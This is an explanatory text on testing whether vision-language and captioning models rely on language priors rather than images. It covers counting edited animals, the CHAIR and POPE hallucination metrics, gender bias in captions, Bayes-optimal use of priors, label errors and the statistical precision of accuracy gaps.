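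A much stronger hint had mixed results. Vo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and o4-mini one labelled example with four legs and one with five, and warned them that the next animal had an unusual number. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%, but the warning ruled out four and the second example suggested five, so the model could have got most of the mammals right without counting. For o4-mini, the share of familiar answers fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy reached only 8.30%. Most of its answers were neither familiar nor right, so the prior can't have been its only problem.

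Two later models, Grok-4 and GPT-5, also failed to solve the test, averaging 17.71% and 30.72%. GPT-5 scored 84.72% on the chess pieces but 4.76% on the animals. Moondream-2B, a very small model trained to locate and count objects, scored 74.36% on the animals, so the pictures contain enough information to count most of the legs.

### Newer models and a wider range of subjects

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) covers more subjects and includes models from 2026. It contains 554 pairs of pictures with 379 subjects, from parrots to T-shirts and flags. An image generator drew each subject with its normal parts and then changed the number of one part, producing a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. The researchers checked every pair by hand. They kept most of the numbers small because other studies had found that models count less accurately as the number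 of objects grows.

The study covered 14 open models, as well as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The main test was multiple choice, and the options were the familiar number, the number in the edited picture and two other numbers. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the unedited pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. The models gave the familiar number for 39.1% of the edited pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%. The familiar number therefore made up 77% of the errors, compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. Results were similar when the models had to supply the number themselves, with 46.8% accuracy on edited pictures.

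These averages also put the pair accuracy between about 41% and 49.5%. It can't be higher than the 49.5% accuracy on the edited pictures, and it can't be more than 8.4 points below that, because the models missed only 8.4% of the unedited pictures. Pooling the two kinds of picture into one score would give about 71%, which would hide most of the failure on the edited pictures.

Accuracy on unedited pictures was a poor guide to accuracy on edited ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on unedited pictures, the highest of any model, but only 47.5% on edited ones. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 64.6% and 62.1% on edited pictures, and GPT-5.6 Luna also scored below the best open models. The researchers turned off extended reasoning for these runs. Turning it on raised four open models' accuracy on edited pictures by an average of 3.8 points, but the researchers did not try this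 with the two closed models.

The gap between 17% in the earlier study and 49.5% here isn't good evidence that models have improved, because the two studies used different pictures as well as different models. A giraffe with five heads is easier to notice than a dog with one extra leg. The kind of edit also made a large difference within *CounterCount*: models gave the familiar number 64–67% of the time when the edit removed a part, compared with 22–36% when it added parts. Accuracy also fell as the number to be counted rose, from 69% when the edited picture showed two parts to 20% when it showed seven or more, so some of these errors may come from poor counting.

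Accuracy rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%, when the models were told that some images had been altered and that they should count only what they saw. Such prompts also had a small effect in the earlier study.

Alzahrani and colleagues also tested what triggers the familiar answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference. Blurring everything except the counted parts, which makes the subject harder to recognise, raised accuracy by 4.3 points and lowered the share of familiar answers by 4.8 points. So the models use the image, at least to recognise a parrot, and then give the number that usually goes with parrots. This prior depends on the image as well as the question, so a test without images can miss it.

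### Controls for edited images

A low score on edited pictures could have causes other than the prior, and testers need controls to exclude them.

The unedited picture is the basic control. If a model can't recognise a puma or give the number of legs pumas have, its failure on a five-legged one isn't evidence that it relies on the prior. But a correct answer on the unedited picture doesn't show that the model can count, since the prior alone would give the same answer.

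A test of counting itself needs objects that don't come in a familiar number, such as plain rectangles. Vo and colleagues compared rectangles with mammals' legs using LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. It distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 49.71% of the time, no better than chance, and answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged ones. It distinguished four rectangles from five 65.52% of the time. The improvement suggests that the prior matters, but a model that so often confuses four rectangles with five would struggle to count legs even without the prior.

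For the five larger models, the nearest equivalent was removing the background or replacing it with something very different. Mean accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and familiar answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. The animal pictures were cropped to the legs, which makes the animal harder to recognise but can also make the legs easier to see. The blurring in *CounterCount* left the counted parts at their original size and had a far smaller effect, although the models and pictures also differed.

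People should also look at the pictures, to check that the edit is visible. Seventy-eight participants counted legs in the animal pictures of Vo and colleagues. They counted correctly for 50% of the edited animals when they saw each picture for 0.2 seconds, and for 93.75% when they saw it for two seconds. This shows that people can see the edits to the animals, but it doesn't show the same for the other tasks. The models did much worse on car logos (0.44%) than on shoe logos (17.57%), possibly because the emblem takes up so little of a car picture. The researchers had placed the logos on cars and shoes after finding that some models could count the four stripes of an altered Adidas logo on a white background.

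In *CounterCount*, people scored 98.9% on unedited pictures and 97.5% on edited ones. Each answer was the majority answer of 25 people, all of whom had passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were edited. Their scores show that the edits are visible, but the comparison with models is somewhat unequal because the people knew that unusual counts might appear, while the models had no such warning in the main test.

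The last control tests whether a model fails because of odd textures or outlines that the image generator may have left. In a sham edit, the same generator redraws a leg or changes something irrelevant without changing the number of legs. If the model still answers correctly, the editing did not cause its failures. Alzahrani and colleagues report no such control, but traces of editing are an unlikely explanation for their main result because they would have to push the models towards the familiar number in particular.

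Vo and colleagues addressed the related worry that a model might behave differently on pictures made by a model from its own family. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 both gave the familiar number for 100% of the animals that Gemini 2.0 Flash had drawn. The models also failed on flags and game boards, which the researchers had drawn with code.

Editing traces are a more serious problem for another of their experiments. They trained a simple classifier on the output of LLaVA-OneVision-S's image encoder, and it separated four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy. They conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and that the language model then overrides it. But if only the five-legged animals were edited, the classifier could have learned to recognise edited pictures instead of counting legs. A sham edit of the four-legged animals would settle this. The classifier did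 equally well on the rectangles, which had no editing traces, so the encoder can probably represent small numbers, but this doesn't show that it detected the extra leg.

### When the familiar answer is the sensible one

Trusting the prior over a picture can be reasonable when the prior is strong and the picture is weak evidence. What looks like a dog's fifth leg might be a tail, another dog's leg or an image generator's mistake. Someone who answers "four" may have judged that dogs have four legs and that the picture is faulty.

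The human checks address the part of this objection about ambiguity. If nearly everyone sees five legs within two seconds, the evidence isn't weak for a person, although it may still be weak for a model with poor image recognition. The part about faulty pictures is harder to dismiss. A model can interpret "How many legs does this animal have?" as a question about the animal rather than the picture, and because it must answer with a single number, it can't say that the picture looks wrong. When Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini labelled examples of five-legged animals, some of its responses disputed the labels.

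If the errors came mainly from distrust of the picture, an explicit instruction to count only what is visible should have removed most of them. The instruction raised accuracy by only 1.87 points in one study and 4.3 in the other. A cleaner test would ask separately how many legs the picture shows and how many such an animal normally has, and let the model add a comment. For a picture of a dog with five legs, the correct answers would be "five" and "four".

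The chess pictures avoid the difficulty, because a board with one piece missing is ordinary and gives no reason to suspect a fault. The five original models still got only 26.25% of those questions right, and 92% of their errors matched the usual number of pieces. GPT-5 got 84.72% right, which is therefore good evidence that it relied less on the usual number in this task. Its 4.76% on the animal pictures is harder to interpret, because its errors could come from the prior, trouble seeing thin legs or doubt about the picture.

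## Testing captions for words the image does not support

"A dog asleep on a sofa" and "a living room with a brown dog" can both be correct captions for the same photograph. A tester therefore can't just check whether the model gave the familiar answer in place of the right one, as with the edited pictures of animals and logos, which each had one right answer, such as "five".

Developers usually score a caption by its overlap with reference captions that people wrote for the same picture, of which COCO provides about five. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a caption shares with the references, and METEOR also matches synonyms. CIDEr gives more weight to sequences that are rare in the dataset, and SPICE compares the objects, properties and relations mentioned. All four can give a higher score to a caption that includes a lucky guess. If many beach photographs contain a surfboard, a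 model that adds "with a surfboard" to every beach caption will often match the references.

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, give an example of a caption that scored well despite a wrong guess. One model described a picture as "a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", and another wrote only that she was talking on a cell phone. There was no bench, but the first caption scored higher on CIDEr (0.87 against 0.54) and SPICE (0.22 against 0.13). The correct caption scored higher only on METEOR (0.26 against 0.23).

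### Counting absent objects

Rohrbach and colleagues therefore proposed CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which ignores the wording and checks only whether the objects in a caption are in the picture. It has a version per object and a version per sentence:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions that mention an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

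Suppose a model writes "a cat on a bed next to a laptop" for one picture and "a man riding a horse" for another. The two captions name five objects. If all of them are in the pictures except the laptop, $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/5, or 20%, and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1/2, or 50%.

A program finds the objects a caption mentions by matching its words to COCO's 80 object categories with a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. It treats an object as present if annotators outlined it or if any reference caption mentions it. It needs both sources because the annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which captions also call "tables", and caption writers leave out many objects.

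On COCO's ordinary test split, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions mentioned an absent object, depending on the model. Models with better overlap scores usually mentioned fewer absent objects, but this did not always hold when a model was trained directly to raise its CIDEr score. For TopDown, a model that weights different parts of the image as it generates a caption, such training raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2 but also raised $\text{CHAIR}_s$ from 8.4% to 13.6%. A simpler model, FC, improved slightly on both measures with the same training.

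### Misread images and likely words

A model might invent a fork because it mistook something in the picture for one, or because "fork" often follows "a plate of food with broccoli and a". Rohrbach and colleagues built two measures to separate these causes:

- *Image consistency* is the probability that a separate classifier, which sees only the image, gives to the object in question.
- *Language consistency* is $1/R$, where $R$ is the word's rank in the predictions of a language model that sees only the preceding words. A word that it ranks first scores 1, and a word that it ranks tenth scores 0.1.

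In the broccoli example, the classifier's top predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model ranked "fork" first. The mistake is therefore more consistent with the language prior than with a misread image.

The researchers then removed parts of TopDown one at a time. Without its attention mechanism, the share of captions that named an absent object rose from 10.8% to 14.2%, and without spatial detail in the image features it rose to 25.7%. The fewer absent objects a version named, the closer its errors were to the classifier's predictions rather than the language model's. FC's errors also shifted from the language model's predictions towards the classifier's during training, which agrees with the theory that networks learn the easy cue first.

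These measures can't identify the cause of a single error. The caption's words before "fork" partly reflect the image, and the classifier may itself predict a surfboard just because the image shows a beach.

Another experiment shows how one wrong word leads to others. Rohrbach and colleagues made a version of TopDown that could not name absent objects and compared its captions with the original's. After the original named an absent object, the words that followed differed between the two captions 47.3% of the time. For instance, after naming an absent cat, the original could go on to name an absent chair. Absent objects appeared late, on average at the sixth word of a nine-word caption, when the model had more of its own text to rely on.

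Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, tested the causes by changing the training. They swapped objects in the training captions to make familiar pairs less predictable, which produced sentences such as "a fork is playing with a dog". They also gave the model a list of object labels, supplied by a detector at test time. For UpDown, the labels alone cut $\text{CHAIR}_s$ from 10.1% to 6.4%, and adding the best form of swapping cut it to 5.9%. For a second model, AoA, the labels cut it from 9.1% to 7.1%, and swapping cut it to 6.2%. Better information about the image helped more than weakening the prior did, although better information also reduces the need for the prior.

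### Known objects in new pairs

CHAIR can be used with any test split, including one that shifts the prior. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2018) made such a split, robust-COCO, in *Neural Baby Talk* by rearranging COCO's training and validation pictures, much as VQA-CP rearranges questions. They listed the object categories in each picture's captions and counted how often each pair of categories occurred together. Starting with the rarest pairs, they moved pictures into the test set while keeping at least half the instances of every category in training. For example, the training pictures include cats and remote controls, but none shows a cat with a remote control. The split has 110,234 training, 3,915 validation and 9,138 test pictures.

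The table compares the scores of Lu and colleagues' own model, NBT, which fills slots in a sentence with the names of detected objects.

| | Ordinary split | Robust split | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 3.0 |
| METEOR | 27.1 | 25.2 | 1.9 |
| CIDEr | 107.2 | 94.1 | 13.1 |
| SPICE | 20.1 | 18.3 | 1.8 |

Lu and colleagues describe the fall as generally two to three points, but that range does not fit CIDEr. No score fell by more than about an eighth of its value, but a caption can leave out the unusual object and still share most of its wording with the references. They therefore also counted how many captions named a new pair of objects that the references mentioned. NBT named the pair for 42.4% of the pictures and UpDown for 39.7%. When the researchers gave NBT the true objects and their locations, it still reached only 45.7%, so poor detection explains little of the failure.

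Invented objects became more common too. Rohrbach and colleagues found that $\text{CHAIR}_s$ rose from 15.4% on the ordinary split to 21.3% on the robust one for FC, and from 8.4% to 11.3% for TopDown. It fell from 7.4% to 6.2% for NBT, but NBT's detector had been trained on the robust test pictures. These differences, like those on VQA-CP, are not strict shift gaps, and here the test pictures differ as well.

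The 42.4% is also hard to judge without knowing how often a model would name the same pair after seeing it in training. Nikolaus, Abdou and colleagues (2019) supply that baseline for a similar test in *Compositional Generalization in Image Captioning*. They chose 24 pairs of a noun with an adjective or verb, such as "black bird", "red bus" and "eat horse", and removed from the training data the pictures whose captions contained them. The model could still learn "black" from pictures of black cats and "bird" from pictures of white birds. At test time, it wrote five captions for each picture of a removed pair, such as a black bird. *Recall@5* is the share of these pictures for which at least one caption contained the pair, with the adjective or verb attached to the right noun.

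With the pairs held out of training, Show, Attend and Tell had an average recall of 3.0%, and UpDown had 6.5%. When the researchers trained UpDown on all the data, including the pairs, its recall was 33.3%. Even that figure is far below 100% because people often don't mention the pair either. When at least one of an image's five reference captions contained the pair, an average of only 1.57 did. On images where all five did, the fully trained model's recall was 75.2%. UpDown's 6.5% should therefore be compared with 33.3%, which implies that holding out a pair removed about four fifths of the recall.

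The captioning models seem to have more difficulty writing an unfamiliar combination than recognising it. Nikolaus and colleagues tested a model that ranks existing captions by how well they fit a picture, and on an adapted version of the measure it scored 46.3% with the pairs held out of training and 47.0% with them included. Reordering a captioning model's own candidates with a ranking component raised recall from 6.5% to 13.2%. The model with reordering had higher METEOR and SPICE scores than UpDown, but lower BLEU (28.8 against 32.6) and CIDEr (92.7 against 98.1), so a developer who looked only at BLEU and CIDEr would have rejected the improvement.

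Most captions left out the unfamiliar pair, either dropping the adjective or using a different one or a vaguer verb. For a small plane, a model might write "white and green airplane". CHAIR would not count this as an error, because the words are true.

### Men, women and snowboards

The prior can also affect a single word in an otherwise accurate caption. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied whether captioning models choose "man" or "woman" by looking at the person or at the surroundings. They labelled a COCO picture "woman" if at least one reference caption used that word and none used "man", and did the reverse for men. Their data had about three pictures of men for every picture of a woman. They fine-tuned a standard captioning model and counted the captions with the wrong gender. Neutral words such as "person" did not count as errors.

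The model got the gender wrong for 34.11% of the women and 4.23% of the men. Its overall error rate was only 12.83% because most of the pictures showed men. On a second test set with 500 pictures of each gender, the overall rate rose to 19.30%. That is close to 19.17%, the average of the two separate rates, so the balanced test gave errors on women more weight but added almost no information.

A strong preference for "man" shows a dataset prior, but not that the model uses snowboards or kitchens as cues. For images with motorcycles, 40% of the human captions that mentioned a person used a male word, compared with 81% of the model's. For images with umbrellas, the figures for female words were 40% and 64%. The model seems to exaggerate the link between object and gender, but its figures could also be higher because it uses fewer gender-neutral words than people do.

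Hiding the person gives better evidence of which gender the model assumes by default. When Burns and colleagues filled in each person's outline with a flat colour, the fine-tuned model used male words more than 3.45 times as often as female ones. Balancing the numbers of men and women in training hardly changed the error rates on the original pictures (12.85% on the ordinary test and 18.30% on the balanced one). The researchers suggest that the links between gender and particular objects remained unbalanced.

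Their method, Equalizer, trains the model to give "man" and "woman" equal probability when the person is hidden and to choose confidently when the person is visible. It cut the error rate to 7.02% on the ordinary test and 8.10% on the balanced one. Some of this drop came from using neutral words more often, since the share of men described that way rose from 20.72% to 36.37%. But the improvement for women doesn't depend on neutral captions, because among captions that gave a woman a gender, the share of wrong ones fell from 42% to 18%.

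Burns and colleagues noticed that annotators sometimes wrote "man" for a snowboarder whose gender was not visible, so some labels counted as correct are guesses from the same prior.

### Longer captions and the 80 objects

CHAIR worked reasonably well for the models of 2018, whose captions were all about as long as COCO's. Vision-language models can write a whole paragraph, which makes $\text{CHAIR}_s$ hard to compare. If each object a model names has an independent probability $q$ of being absent, then a caption that names $n$ objects contains at least one mistake with probability

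$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 5\%$, this is about 10% for two objects and 40% for ten, although the model is equally reliable in both cases.

In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) showed how much the prompt matters by asking five models for either "a short caption" or "a brief description" of the same pictures.

| | Words, caption | Words, description | $\text{CHAIR}_s$, caption | $\text{CHAIR}_s$, description | $\text{CHAIR}_i$, caption | $\text{CHAIR}_i$, description |
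|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 | 98.5 | 25.4 | 76.8 | 14.8 | 30.2 |
| LLaVA | 64.3 | 90.7 | 32.7 | 62.7 | 10.5 | 18.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 | 116.2 | 9.5 | 31.5 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

$\text{CHAIR}_i$ also rose, so the longer texts were less reliable per object. A model may name the obvious objects first and guess the rest. InstructBLIP's low scores may be largely due to its captions being only about eight words long. *Not Blind but Silenced* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported a $\text{CHAIR}_s$ of 50.9% and a $\text{CHAIR}_i$ of 13.2% for InstructBLIP with ordinary decoding. The test conditions probably account for much of the difference. In the same study, LLaVA-NeXT, a newer model, scored 40.7% and 12.1%. Comparing that 40.7% with TopDown's 8.4% would make it seem that captioning had become far worse since 2018.

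The list of 80 categories also distorts comparisons because it includes surfboards and dining tables but not lamps, hats or trees, so a model can invent any of those without penalty. CHAIR doesn't check colours, numbers or actions either, so "sheep grazing" counts as correct for an image of sheep standing in a barn. It can also count a real object as invented, such as a small cup that a long description mentions but the annotators overlooked. Testers who use CHAIR should therefore fix the prompt and the length limit, and report how many objects each model names, since a model can also lower its score by saying less.

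### Asking about objects that aren't there

Li and colleagues proposed a test that avoids free text altogether. POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) asks a model yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". They took 500 COCO pictures and asked about three present and three absent objects in each. They chose the absent objects in three ways:

1. In the *random* setting, they drew them at random from the categories not in the picture.
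2. In the *popular* setting, they used the categories that are most frequent in the whole dataset.
3. In the *adversarial* setting, they used the categories that most often occur together with the objects in the picture. For a dining table, these might include a chair or a fork.

The pictures and the wording stay the same across the three settings, and the right answer for an absent object is always "no". A model that relies only on the picture should therefore answer "yes" to absent objects about equally often in the random, popular and adversarial settings. If the rate rises from random to popular, the model is probably biased towards frequent objects. If it rises again in the adversarial setting, the objects in the picture are probably acting as spurious cues for the absent ones.

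InstructBLIP's accuracy was 88.73%, 81.37% and 74.37% in the three settings. It recognised present objects about equally well in all three (93–94%), so almost all of the drop comes from absent ones. Its false "yes" rate works out at about 16%, 31% and 45%. The objects that models invented in free text also followed the dataset prior. In four other models, on average 42–55% of the invented objects in a picture belonged to the ten most frequent of COCO's 80 categories.

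The comparison fails if a model says "yes" to nearly everything, as three of the five models did. MultiModal-GPT scored about 50% in every setting, but the lack of a drop doesn't mean that it ignored the prior. Li and colleagues' preferred score, F1, hides this problem because a model that always says "yes" gets 66.7%. LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.67% and 68.65% across four wordings of the question, which Li and colleagues cite as evidence that POPE is more stable than CHAIR, but constant agreement would produce similar scores. Testers should report the false "yes" rate directly.

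Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in later models, although the models they tested date from 2023 and early 2024. The table gives accuracy in per cent with ordinary decoding.

| | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra | 84.03 | 82.29 | 78.25 |
| InstructBLIP | 84.94 | 80.14 | 75.03 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.62 | 83.42 | 80.13 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 89.74 | 85.48 | 80.12 |

LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy and F1 scores imply false "yes" rates of about 4% in the random setting and 22% in the adversarial one. The newer open models that Lan and colleagues tested in 2026 scored 94–98% on POPE, so their scores can't differ much between settings.

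At that level, labeling errors become a serious problem. *RePOPE* (2025) rechecked the images and found that COCO's annotation errors were unevenly spread across the three settings, and correcting them changed the ranking of models. Adversarial questions ask about objects that are likely to be in the image, and an annotator may have missed one that is there. A model that correctly answers "yes" can then appear to be relying on a language prior. After dropping ambiguous questions, the corrected version keeps 2,774 random, 2,727 popular and 2,684 adversarial ones.

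*SpecLook* (2026) shows how much wrong labels in POPE can inflate the error count of a strong system. Its method accepts some of a model's answers after a single look at the image, and 234 of these accepted answers were wrong by the original POPE labels. With the corrected labels, 137 of them were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 were still errors. Label mistakes probably make up a smaller share of all errors, because the accepted answers were the ones selected as reliable. Still, a difference of a few points between POPE's settings is weak evidence of a prior unless the tester uses the corrected labels.

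## Interpreting the drop in accuracy

Wrong labels, like those in POPE, are only one of several rival explanations for a shift gap:

- The shifted items may be harder than the ordinary ones.
- Their labels may contain more mistakes.
- The model may perceive the evidence poorly, especially for answers it has rarely seen.
- The model may have weak evidence and rely on the prior because that is the best it can do.

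The last explanation is the least obvious, because a model can have an enormous shift gap without making any mistake in its reasoning.

### When the prior is the best guide

Suppose 90% of the fridges in the training data are white and 10% are black, and a model's vision gets the colour right 80% of the time. A fridge that looks black to the model may be a black fridge seen correctly, which happens in $0.1 \times 0.8 = 8\%$ of all cases, or a white fridge seen wrongly, which happens in $0.9 \times 0.2 = 18\%$. So a fridge that looks black still has an $18/26$, or about 69%, chance of being white.

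A *Bayes-optimal* model, which makes the best possible use of its evidence and the training frequencies, therefore answers "white" every time. It scores 90% on an in-distribution test and 10% on a test with the proportions reversed.

If 10% of fridges are black and the model's vision is right 95% of the time, then 9.5% of fridges are black and look black to the model, while 4.5% look black but aren't. A fridge that looks black is therefore probably black, so the Bayes-optimal model follows the image and scores 95% on both tests.

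| Vision right | Rule | 90% white | 10% white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Always answer "white" (optimal) | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| 80% | Follow the image | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 95% | Follow the image (optimal) | 95% | 95% | 0 |

If a share $\pi$ of the fridges is white and vision is right with probability $v$, following the image is optimal only when $v > \pi$. The gap between ordinary and reversed accuracy therefore depends on the strength of the visual evidence as well as on the prior. It can take any value between the gap for a model that always follows the image and the gap for one that always answers "white". Suppose $\pi = 0.9$, and half of the pictures allow 95% accuracy while the other half allow only 80%. The optimal model follows the image on the clearer half and answers "white" on the rest, scoring 92.5% on the ordinary test and 52.5% on the reversed one.

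"Always answer white" is still a shortcut by the definition used so far, since it fails on black fridges, where reading the colour would work four times out of five. But the gap shows only that the model uses the prior, not that it uses the prior too much. The distinction affects the remedy, because a model that uses the prior appropriately needs better vision or clearer pictures, while one that gives too little weight to good evidence needs different training.

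Hermann and colleagues build this distinction into their measure of shortcut bias. They place 900 probe points on a grid that covers every combination of the shortcut and the intended feature, and record which class the network gives at each point. *Reliance* is the network's agreement with a rule based only on the shortcut, minus its agreement with a rule based only on the intended feature. The bias is then

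$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

A tester needs to know the optimal classifier to calculate this, which is possible for synthetic data but not for photographs of kitchens. The model's answer probabilities offer a rougher check. In the fridge example with 80% vision, the optimal model gives "black" a probability of 31% when the fridge looks black and 3% when it looks white. A blind model gives it 10% in both cases. Both models have the same accuracy because they always answer "white", even though the optimal model uses the picture and the blind model doesn't.

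The tester can also remove the prior from the output by dividing each answer's probability by its training frequency and rescaling. For the fridge that looks black, this raises the probability of black from 31% to 80%, which is how often the model's vision is right. After the correction, the blind model gives each answer 50% for every picture. The correction assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate, but networks are often overconfident.

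Trained networks don't necessarily behave like the optimal model, either. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study tasks easy enough that a model should succeed without the spurious cue, yet linear classifiers trained by gradient descent still use it. The researchers trace this to geometric and statistical skews that the cue causes in the data. Puli and colleagues likewise found models that relied on a shortcut even though the intended feature determined every answer. Weak evidence from the intended feature may explain a drop in accuracy, but the tester has to check whether the evidence was in fact weak.

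### Harder items and wrong labels

Rearranging a dataset by answer can also change how difficult the questions are. For instance, VQA-CE's counterexamples include fewer yes/no questions than its easy set. One way to estimate the effect of difficulty is to test a model that was not trained on the dataset's training data.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) examines this drop using CIFAR-10.2, a new test set that imitates the way CIFAR-10 was made. Models trained on CIFAR-10 do worse on it. If the drop came entirely from patterns peculiar to CIFAR-10's training pictures, models trained only on ImageNet should do equally well on both test sets. The researchers tested such models on both, limiting their answers to the relevant classes. The gap was smaller than for the CIFAR-10 models, but the ImageNet models still did worse on the new pictures. Miller and colleagues conclude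 that the drop comes partly from training and partly from the new pictures being harder for current methods, though people do about equally well on both sets.

This check works less well for a language prior. A model trained on other pictures has probably learned from them that bananas are yellow, so it may share the prior that the shifted test targets.

Wrong labels lower accuracy more on a shifted test because they make up a larger share of the rare answers. If a dataset has 900 white fridges and 100 black ones, and annotators give 2% of each the wrong colour, 18 white fridges are labelled "black" and two black ones "white". Of the 116 fridges labelled "black", 18 are really white, so almost 16% of the rare labels are wrong, compared with 0.2% of the common ones. A model that identifies every colour correctly would score 99.8% on the head (fridges labelled "white") and 84.5% on the tail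 (those labelled "black"), a gap of 15 points caused by label errors alone rather than by shortcuts, weak perception or difficult questions.

### Checks that separate the explanations

Testers can look at the direction of the errors, give a model perfect perception, or train a model on data with a stronger bias. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the drop in accuracy.

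| Explanation | Errors on tail items | Gap with perfect perception | Gap after more biased training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | Spread over many answers | Remains | About the same |
| Wrong labels | Often the head answer, which is really right | Remains, if the model receives the true facts | About the same |
| Weak perception | Answers that look similar | Disappears | About the same |
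| Sensible use of the prior | Head answers | Disappears | Grows if the evidence is weak |
| Excessive use of the prior | Head answers | May remain | Grows |

The *direction of errors* is the easiest check, since it needs only the model's existing answers. It is useless when a question has only two answer options. If they are "black" and "white", every wrong answer about a black fridge is "white", whatever caused the error.

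One question in GQA-OOD, Kervadec and colleagues' test of rare answers within groups of similar questions, is "Which kind of clothing is white?" The correct answer is "glove", but LXMERT and UpDown both answered "coat", and the blind LSTM answered "shirt". Across the tail questions, LXMERT gave a common (head) answer more often as the right answer became rarer. Harder questions alone would not explain this pattern. But wrong labels and sensible use of the prior also produce apparent errors towards the head, so the check narrows the possible explanations without identifying a single one.

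Kervadec and colleagues also try to infer whether a model is reasoning from how common its answers are. They label a model "reasoning" when it correctly gives an answer that is rare both in the data and among its own predictions, and "biased" when it wrongly gives a frequent answer in place of a rare one. By this measure, LXMERT seems to reason on yes/no and either/or questions and to rely on bias in open ones. The "reasoning" label is too generous, because a model can give a rare answer correctly without reasoning. Their blind LSTM gets 24.0% of the tail test questions right without any image input, and a guess on a question with two options is right half the time.

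When a tester removes a cue, the direction of the change in accuracy matters as well as its size. Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, put a small magenta patch on every picture from two groups of classes, then compared accuracy with the patch visible and with a black square over it. A network trained from scratch scored 62.8% with the patch visible and 60.8% with it covered. This is a slight sign of reliance, but the difference is within the variation between runs. A network that had first learned other classes, and kept rehearsing them, scored 60.1% with the patch visible and 67.6% with it covered. The patch had a larger effect on this network, but it lowered accuracy, so it was a distraction rather than a useful shortcut.

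### An oracle and a deliberately biased model

An *oracle* here is a model that receives the true contents of a picture instead of its pixels. Kervadec and colleagues trained one on GQA, giving it the annotators' list of the objects in each picture, with the objects' properties and relations. They trained it on the same questions as the other models, so the same answers were frequent in its training data.

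On the validation questions, the other models' accuracy dropped steeply as the researchers restricted the tail to rarer answers. The oracle's accuracy stayed almost flat, as did the share of tail questions that it gave a head answer. A model can therefore learn from these imbalanced data without depending much on the prior if its evidence is good. This fits the fridge example, in which better vision removed the gap although the training frequencies stayed the same. The oracle's result also counts against the idea that questions with rare answers require harder reasoning.

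The oracle can't rule out wrong labels, however. A program generated GQA's questions and answers from the same annotations that the oracle receives. If an annotator recorded a brown shirt as blue, the mistake is in both the oracle's input and the answer key, so the oracle's wrong answer is scored as correct. Small or hidden objects also don't affect the oracle, so its flat curve doesn't show whether they are more common among the tail questions. Oracle results exist only for the validation questions, because the annotations for the test pictures are not public.

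Perfect perception helped the captioning model of Lu and colleagues less. When given the true objects and their locations, the model named unfamiliar pairs of objects only slightly more often.

A *positive control* is a model that the tester has deliberately made more biased, to check whether the test detects the difference. Kervadec and colleagues trained UpDown (which they call BUTD) on GQA's balanced training set, in which answer frequencies are partly evened out, and separately on the raw set. Because the raw set is ten times larger, they split it into ten parts and averaged the results. The table shows percentage accuracy on the validation questions.

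| | All GQA questions | Widest tail | Narrower tail | Rarest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on balanced data | 60.7 | 45.4 | 33.8 | 24.6 |
| Trained on raw data | 59.8 | 41.9 | 29.5 | 18.3 |
| Difference in points | 0.9 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Relative difference, as reported | 1.4% | 7.7% | 12.9% | 25.7% |

The two models' accuracies differ by 1.4% overall but by 25.7% on the rarest answers. These are relative differences, so part of the increase comes from dividing by smaller scores. But the absolute difference also grows, from 0.9 to 6.3 points, and scores on the rarest answers vary by only about half a point between training runs. Tail accuracy is clearly sensitive to something that barely shows in overall accuracy.

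The prior need not be the only cause of the drop in accuracy. As in the experiment by Si and colleagues, a larger share of frequent answers in training leaves fewer rare ones to learn from, so the model trained on raw data may also have become worse at recognising blue roses. The direction of its errors would help separate these two causes, and so would an oracle trained on the raw data, because poor recognition could not affect it.

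### How precise is the gap?

LXMERT scored 57.7% on GQA-OOD's 1,733 head test questions and 49.8% on its 1,063 tail questions. If each question is an independent trial, the standard error of the 7.9-point gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.577 \times 0.423}{1733} + \frac{0.498 \times 0.502}{1063}} \approx 0.0194.$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 3.8 points, so the gap could plausibly be between 4.1 and 11.7 points. The gap is very unlikely to be zero, but the estimate of its size is imprecise.

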